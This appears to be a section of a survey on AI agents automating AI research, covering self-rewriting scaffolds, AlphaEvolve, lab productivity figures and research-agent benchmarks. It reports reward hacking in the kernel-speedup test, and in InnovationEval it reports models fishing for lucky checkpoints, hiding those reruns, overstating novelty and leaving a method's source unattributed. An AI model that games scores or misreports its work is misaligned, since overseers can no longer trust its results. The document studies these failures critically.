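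In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new best version. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a higher grade means the agent is spending its money better.

The outer agent was Weco's commercial research agent, which people had built over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agent began as a simpler, related agent running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the inner agent. Seven of them raised its grade, from 0.703 to 0.778 in total, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-built agent. Two further runs produced only two and four successful rewrites.

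The starting agent kept refining its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its work into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites. It usually picks the strategy with a rule known as UCB1, which in its standard form chooses the one with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of attempts and n is the number made with that strategy. The second term is large for strategies the agent has rarely tried, so the agent doesn't abandon them after one bad result. The final agent also replaced the full history with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left more money for further attempts.

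Weco then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
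| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The final agent is clearly better than the one it started from, but its lead over the human-built agent is less convincing. The difference is tiny on FML-Bench and about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the large lead on WeatherBench 2 comes from three runs of a single task. It wins decisively on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down one on that benchmark. Matching two years of engineering in eight days is still impressive, even though the agent built over those two years did the rewriting.

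Each run in the comparison was cheap, with a limit of $5 on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and $15 on WeatherBench 2. But grading one version of the agent takes many runs and costs far more than writing it. Srikanth and colleagues give no total cost for the eight days, but they call further repetitions prohibitively expensive.

For most of this work, the human-built agent ran the outer loop, so the improved agents did no improving themselves. Weco then ran what it calls an ignition test. It put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps and compared the results with those of the human-built agent in the same role. Each agent had three runs. The agent from step 47 averaged a final grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent averaged 0.782. The agent from step 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but with so few runs that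 difference could easily be chance.

This result is less encouraging than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where letting improved agents do the rewriting clearly helped. One plausible reason is that the Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with a very basic agent, which left plenty of room for improvement, while the human-built agent in Weco's test was already good at the job. So far, there is evidence that self-improvement can beat a weak starting point, but not that it speeds up once the agent is strong.

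### Improving the code that trains models: AlphaEvolve

A more direct way to get better models is to improve the code that trains them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that searches for better algorithms, and the agent has already improved Google's training code. People choose the problem and write the evaluator, the program that scores each solution.

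One of these problems concerned a kernel, a small, heavily used routine that runs directly on the chips. This kernel multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers) while Google trains its Gemini models, and it has to divide each multiplication into pieces that the chips can handle. The search for a better division followed AlphaEvolve's usual cycle:

1. Engineers supply a working program, instructions and an evaluator.
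2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Two Gemini models propose changes to the code. The faster one supplies many ideas, and the more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it. For a kernel, it has to check that the answers are still right and measure the speed.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

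AlphaEvolve can keep its database from filling up with near-copies of the same program by maintaining several separate populations of programs or by keeping the best program of each type (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). This gives unusual approaches time to develop.

The new kernel was 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast one could not have saved more than that, which is another example of Amdahl's law. A 1 percent saving multiplies effective compute by about 1.01, so it would take roughly 70 such gains to double it.

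AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a standard routine in language models, by up to 32.5 percent. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide, and it simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

The labour saved may matter more than any of these percentages. Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks of work and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers can therefore attempt many improvements that would not have been worth weeks of their time. But they still have to find a problem worth solving and a reliable way to score the solutions.

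Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google engineers now use the system regularly in designing TPUs, and that it took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a far bigger gain than Gemini's 1 percent, perhaps because Klarna's code was less efficient to begin with. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether those savings have kept growing.

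The method has also spread beyond Google's staff. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release of AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Other researchers now use evolutionary search to find new training methods as well as faster code. Chen and colleagues mention POISE, which discovers reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models.

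### Why the gains level off

A scaffold can only organise the abilities of the model inside it, though sometimes that helps a great deal. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with Weco's final scaffold beat Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, with the original scaffold. But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. Once a scaffold's obvious weaknesses are fixed, further progress depends on a better model, and in both AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine, someone else has to supply that model.

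Some recent systems have eased this limit. *SIA* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026) summarises a paper on a system that updates the scaffold and the weights in a single loop, and gains more than it does from updating either alone. A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues describe, went further and ran all the post-training (the stage after pretraining) of a 30-billion-parameter model. People set the goal and the range of options, but over several weeks the system chose the data and methods, launched the training runs and decided which results to keep without human intervention. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

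A weak evaluator is harder to replace than a weak model. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests that run the code, models trained or prompted to judge quality, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. In the papers they surveyed, self-improvement worked better with higher-ranked evaluators. They observed this pattern rather than measuring it, but it fits the examples well. AlphaEvolve can evaluate a kernel by timing it, while no program can reliably score a research plan.

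The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that even a good test eventually saturates, and improvement then slows or stops. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs have developed a method in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. In principle this removes the limit on improvement, but it also removes the fixed standard that showed whether the agents were getting better. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether evolving evaluators will escape their own biases or reinforce them.

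Agents can also raise a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. Weco tested for this by asking agents to speed up kernels, a kind of task that AIDE² had not trained on. It counted a kernel as a hack if it looked faster on its own but lost more than half of that speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a real model. Of 38 cases, the starting agent hacked 21 (55 percent), the final agent 12 (32 percent) and the human-built agent 15 (39 percent). The improvement over the starting agent is encouraging, but the final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three cases.

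Nobody knows which of the rewrites reduced the hacking. Separating public from private scores probably helped keep bad rewrites out. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the public score but failed on the private one, so a system with only public scores might have kept them. Scaling up could make matters worse, though. Srikanth and colleagues, citing *SpecBench* (2026), report that the gap between the scores coding agents see and how well their work performs widens on longer and more complex tasks.

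A-Evolve-Training is a more hopeful example. Partway through, the system's internal score was reaching record highs while its results on the outside leaderboard did not improve. The system detected this mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. It could do so only because it had the leaderboard for comparison.

An AI system that revises its own work without outside evidence tends to repeat itself. In one experiment in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models ended up mostly rewording what they had already written. A single check against outside evidence in the third round led them to add new information again. In theory, a model trained only on its own output also gradually loses variety and accuracy. This is called model collapse,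 and it is also a worry about AI-written text on the web. Most practical systems get some outside information, but nobody has yet worked out the minimum they need.

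## How much of the work of building AI is done by AI?

AI now writes more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, and the company estimates that AI leads about a quarter of its research and development. People still choose the problems, decide what counts as success and judge which results to believe. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, and their most striking numbers are for code or agent use, which are poor measures of how much faster the research goes.

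### An engineer's day with agents

Until early 2025, a research engineer who wanted help from AI usually asked a chatbot for a snippet of code and pasted it into an editor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this changed once agents could run code as well as write it. An engineer now gives an agent a goal, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing, and access to the relevant systems. The agent looks for a likely cause, changes something, runs a test and tries again. Meanwhile, the engineer may have several more agents working on other problems, and those agents can start agents of their own.

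In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude a short text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days.

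Before an engineer at Anthropic can merge a change into the company's shared code, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Because it would have missed the rest, people still need to review code, but they can't keep up with the agents, so human review has become a bottleneck.

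Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff increasingly do "meta-work", the study's term for building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring their output. Junior technical positions also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. This is what one would expect if agents were taking over the work that juniors used to do, though a growing company might move toward senior staff anyway.

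OpenAI reported a similar change in September 2026. Attendance has fallen this year at the office hours where several of its teams help researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. This evidence is indirect but fairly convincing, because it is based on what researchers do rather than their opinions of the tools.

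AI still often needs human help with longer tasks. Over a recent six-month period, OpenAI's researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks AI completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

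OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were producing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. The comparison counts tokens, which would make planning look small in any case, because a decision to abandon a research direction can fit in a sentence while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines.

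### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic has published several figures on how much of the work Claude does, each using a different definition. The figures for September and the third quarter come from a securities filing the company made in October 2026.

| Measure | Period | Figure | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code | May 2026 | Over 80 percent | Lines merged into the company's code that it could trace to Claude |
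| Claude's share of code | September 2026 | Over 90 percent | The company's code contributions |
| Code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines merged per day by the typical engineer |
| Code per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Code contributed per day |
| Success on the most open-ended tasks | May 2026 | 76 percent | Coding sessions that clearly succeeded without corrections |
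| Output with AI | March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Estimates by 130 research staff of their own output, compared with having no AI |

Claude's share of the code has certainly risen fast. It was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The last increase, from 80 to 90 percent, is less certain. The May figure is conservative because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders were already citing 90 percent or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

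A high share also doesn't mean that people write much less code than before. If an engineer still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5 percent when total output reached eight times the 2024 level, and about 98 percent at 45 times. The share approaches 100 percent as Claude writes more, even if the extra code isn't needed.

The two figures for code per engineer are hard to interpret as measures of productivity. If they count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Yet in August, midway through the later quarter, Anthropic did not believe AI was even doubling the pace of its AI research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

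Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, comes closer to measuring useful work. It rose by 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the results and may have missed some of the mistakes that Claude itself missed. The mix of tasks also changes as staff learn what the agents do well. Still, a rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss as judging error, and Anthropic found that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, even on the hardest tasks.

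Code that works can still be hard for the next engineer to understand. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree.

### Where the 26 percent comes from

Code is only part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, though people still supervise it.

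Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 task categories and weighted each by the staff time it takes. Its own models then rated how far Claude had taken over each category. The rating scale builds on work by Epoch AI, which had listed over sixty tasks in AI development and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. Epoch AI based the list on published research and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

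In effect, the estimate adds up the staff time in the categories Claude leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that debugging takes 15 percent of staff time, preparing data takes 11 percent and choosing experiments takes 8 percent. If Claude leads the first two and nothing else, the total is 26 percent.

This is compatible with Claude writing over 90 percent of the code, because Claude can write all the code for a task without leading it. For example, an engineer may work out the design, have Claude write every line, and then spend days interpreting the results.

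Weighting by time treats every hour of work as equally important. A research lead might spend one afternoon choosing the experiment that will occupy thousands of chips for a month, and a bad choice would waste far more than that afternoon. If people keep the short but important decisions, the 26 percent overstates how much of the outcome depends on Claude. The weights also shift over time, because staff spend less time on a task once Claude does it well. Recent timesheets would therefore give less weight to the categories Claude has taken over, while older ones would describe a job that people no longer do.

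A cutoff can also make steady progress look sudden. If Claude fell just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have put them all above the cutoff by August. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The cutoff can hide AI's contribution too, since a task on which Claude does a third of the work adds nothing to the total.

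A list of categories can also leave out the work between tasks, such as noticing that two teams' results conflict or that everyone is working on the wrong problem. Narayanan expects people to keep doing this work.

Anthropic used its own models as raters, a weakness that outsiders could help fix. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could rate a sample of the same tasks and see how often they agree with the models. Until then, 26 percent is best treated as a rough estimate, more useful for following a trend than for comparing companies.

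### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own cost is probably lower. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly.

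Emberson, of Epoch AI, calculated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. That rate can't last long, because if the median researcher's $600 a day doubled every month for a year, it would reach about $2.5 million a day. Growth in use is good evidence that researchers find agents useful, but weaker evidence that agents produce results, since researchers presumably don't pay for them themselves.

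OpenAI's research agents now also run for 3.1 hours for every hour its researchers work. Before June, they ran for fewer hours than people worked. Anthropic's ratio is higher, at six agent hours for every employee hour by August, but Wilmers and colleagues looked at employees across the company, while OpenAI counted only its research organisation. Neither ratio measures AI's share of the work, because an agent can finish a task much faster than a person would, or spend hours on a mistake.

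The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI acknowledges it also had much more computing power than in 2025, so it can't attribute the whole increase to AI agents. Its November update lists experiments and lines of code among the outputs of research, but an experiment is a means to a result, and agents make it easy to run experiments that produce no new knowledge.

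OpenAI says nearly 98 percent of its employees use its coding agent, Codex, up from about 40 percent in August 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every number in the announcement comes from the company that sells Codex. The share of staff who use a tool is also a weak measure of how much work it does, because someone who asks it one question a week counts as a user.

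Other disclosures report a result but not the share of the work done by AI. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* recounts that OpenAI announced its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself, and that Google DeepMind announced one of its models had made its own training more efficient. A result like the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time doesn't show how much of Google's engineering work is done by AI.

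Outside accounts are scarce. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from October, described a new report as "a rare look" at how AI companies are trying to build self-improving systems. Outsiders can sometimes measure the work directly when a company develops software in public. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code and used language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours of work on 8 percent of the contributors' days, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

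### Why the numbers overstate productivity

Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to that job for four years. It gained fewer errors, which may be worth a lot, but probably not four years of an engineer's salary.

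AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for code they would once have done without. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that AI could write 90 percent of an engineer's code and still less than double the engineer's productivity, because much of the extra code would have very little value. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

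Surveys avoid the problem of counting worthless lines of code, but people are poor judges of their own speed. The 130 researchers in Anthropic's poll had to imagine doing the same projects without AI, which some had not tried for a long time. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the researchers' median estimate of fourfold. Redwood Research objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such a large gain in labour should have had a visible effect on the company's overall progress, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough to double that progress.

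Wilmers and colleagues have better evidence that the gains are real. They followed the same employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the result isn't just due to keen users already being more productive. The company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and these measures are harder to inflate than lines of code. However, people may adopt new tools just as their workload grows, in which case some of the rise in output would come from extra effort rather than the tools.

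A randomised trial deals with that problem, and METR ran one between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers and gave them 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

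The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study included so few people, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 40 percent. But even a 2 percent slowdown would be far from the 20 percent saving the developers believed they had made.

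These developers knew their projects extremely well, which probably left less for AI to add than in unfamiliar code, and the tools were much weaker than those of late 2026. The 19 percent figure therefore doesn't show how AI affects work at Anthropic today. It is more relevant that the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the staff in Anthropic's poll overestimated by that much, but the trial is a good reason to doubt their median.

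In August 2025, METR (2026) began repeating the measurement with newer tools and a larger group of developers, but in February 2026 it concluded that the data were unreliable. Many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do even some of their tasks without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the results would tend to understate its benefit.

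*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects some online posts that said the follow-up had found an 18 percent productivity gain, because METR considered the data too compromised to support a figure. The developers' refusal shows how much they valued the tools, but the first trial had already found that developers could value a tool that slowed them down. A new trial would be even harder to run inside a leading AI company. One Anthropic employee had written no code by hand for about five months and would need some practice before joining a control group that worked without AI.

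## Can AI agents do AI research on their own?

AI agents can now carry out a well-defined experiment faster than most people, and on some problems they choose the next experiment about as well as an expert. They are much less reliable at judging whether an idea is worth pursuing or whether the evidence supports it. When agents have taken on something like a whole research project, the results have ranged from a clear win over human researchers to outright rejection. The results seem to depend largely on how easily the agents could check their work and on the quality of the human work they had to match.

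### Carrying out a specified experiment

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

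This doesn't make Claude 13 times as good as a person, who would presumably get well past a 4-fold speedup if given a month. A 52-fold speedup is also possible only when the starting code is far slower than it could be, and code already in production usually has much less room for improvement. But Anthropic gave every model the same test, so the rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is good evidence that agents have improved very quickly at this kind of work.

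Newer models also do well against strong human-built software. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives an agent 24 hours and one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, to compress a body of text as tightly as possible. At a cost of $443, Claude Fable 5.2 got it down to 1.2505 bits per byte, less than 1 percent larger than the 1.2435 reached by NNCP, an established compression program. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 5 to 6 percent behind NNCP.

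### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide what to try next when pursuing a research goal. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were judged better 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

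These figures don't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model and a researcher are equally good, and each independently chooses badly one time in five. If the model is tested only on the moments when the researcher chose badly, it will have the better suggestion at least 80 percent of the time. In practice, a moment that misleads a researcher is probably hard for a model too, so an equally good model would score less than that, but nobody knows how much less.

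The selection affects all the models in the same way, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing them with people. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison with experts. It has eight problems from AI development, in areas such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. A model therefore can't make up for badly chosen experiments by coding well. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100.

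Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the same problems through the same coding agent. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard, and a model's score is

chip time the expert needed to reach a result / chip time the model needed to reach it

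A model scores 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a result that took an expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate shows no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved much more in how quickly they reach a good result than in the quality of their final results.

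The problems in TasteVal also come with a quick and accurate score after each experiment, which most research lacks. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores visible. But losing about half its score would erase most of Opus 5.5's lead.

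The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. Two training runs of the same method can give slightly different scores, so the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested whether AI could do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. According to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief*, the models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and fell short in designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. This doesn't directly contradict TasteVal, since Epoch AI's tasks are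 closer to the version with the score hidden.

### An open problem with a clear score

The strongest evidence that AI agents can do research on their own comes from an Anthropic project on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. This problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another.

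Success on this problem has a natural scale. The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method closes is

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that brings the strong model to 70 closes half the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers first spent seven days on four of the most promising methods from earlier work and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents then worked for five more days and closed 97 percent. In the example above, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, so at least seven were working in parallel, and their models and training runs cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

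The agents had far more working time than the two researchers, but this is partly the point of the experiment, because a company can run hundreds of agent-hours in a week for less than it would cost to hire another team. The result has more serious limits. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' success did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, with 4 billion parameters in the strong one and half a billion in the weak one. With a fixed score and 800 hours of attempts, the agents may have found methods that suited those particular models.

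A follow-up did better in this respect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

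Eight hours is very little time for a person to develop a training method, so the comparison favours the agents. The larger model is also still small, at 4.7 times the size of the first. But the second project shows that the first project's success was not limited to one problem, and that agents can find methods that work beyond the exact setting they searched in.

### Reinventing a published training method

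Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares AI agents' inventions with a successful human one, a training method called SDPO that researchers published in early 2026. In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns only from a single score for each attempt. SDPO also trains the model to act on text feedback, such as an error message explaining why a program crashed. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) and no internet access.

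*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved only 15 percent. Sol seems to have got even this much by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Epoch AI graded the agents by checking what their methods contributed. This was essential because both models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, whereas TasteVal's experts repeated experiments to avoid fooling themselves. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's left its reruns out. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer and more useful than they were.

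Agents had trouble making SDPO work even when they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves. Epoch AI also gave the task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

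InnovationEval's selection effect runs in the opposite direction to the one in Anthropic's next-step test, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already proved successful. Most human researchers given the same problem and the same chips would not invent SDPO either. The agents could not match a notable human success, which is a much higher standard than matching a typical researcher. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

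### Papers that passed peer review, and two that failed

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before it is accepted. The AI company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its Zochi system had produced a paper accepted for the main programme of ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

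Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why these successes are weak evidence. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had repeated the review. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the acceptances.

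Kirgis and colleagues instead used graders who already knew the problem well. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an agent, and had researchers from the original study grade the agent's paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full access to the web.

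The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without human help, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues asked beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering but somewhat too optimistic about the research, putting the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept at a median of 30 percent.

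Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no solution of the kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed its work, called this inference "a huge leap".

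Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to five causes:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment.
- They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
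- They gradually stopped following instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

The AI reviewer of their drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. This might suggest that AI can already recognise weak research better than it can fix it. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

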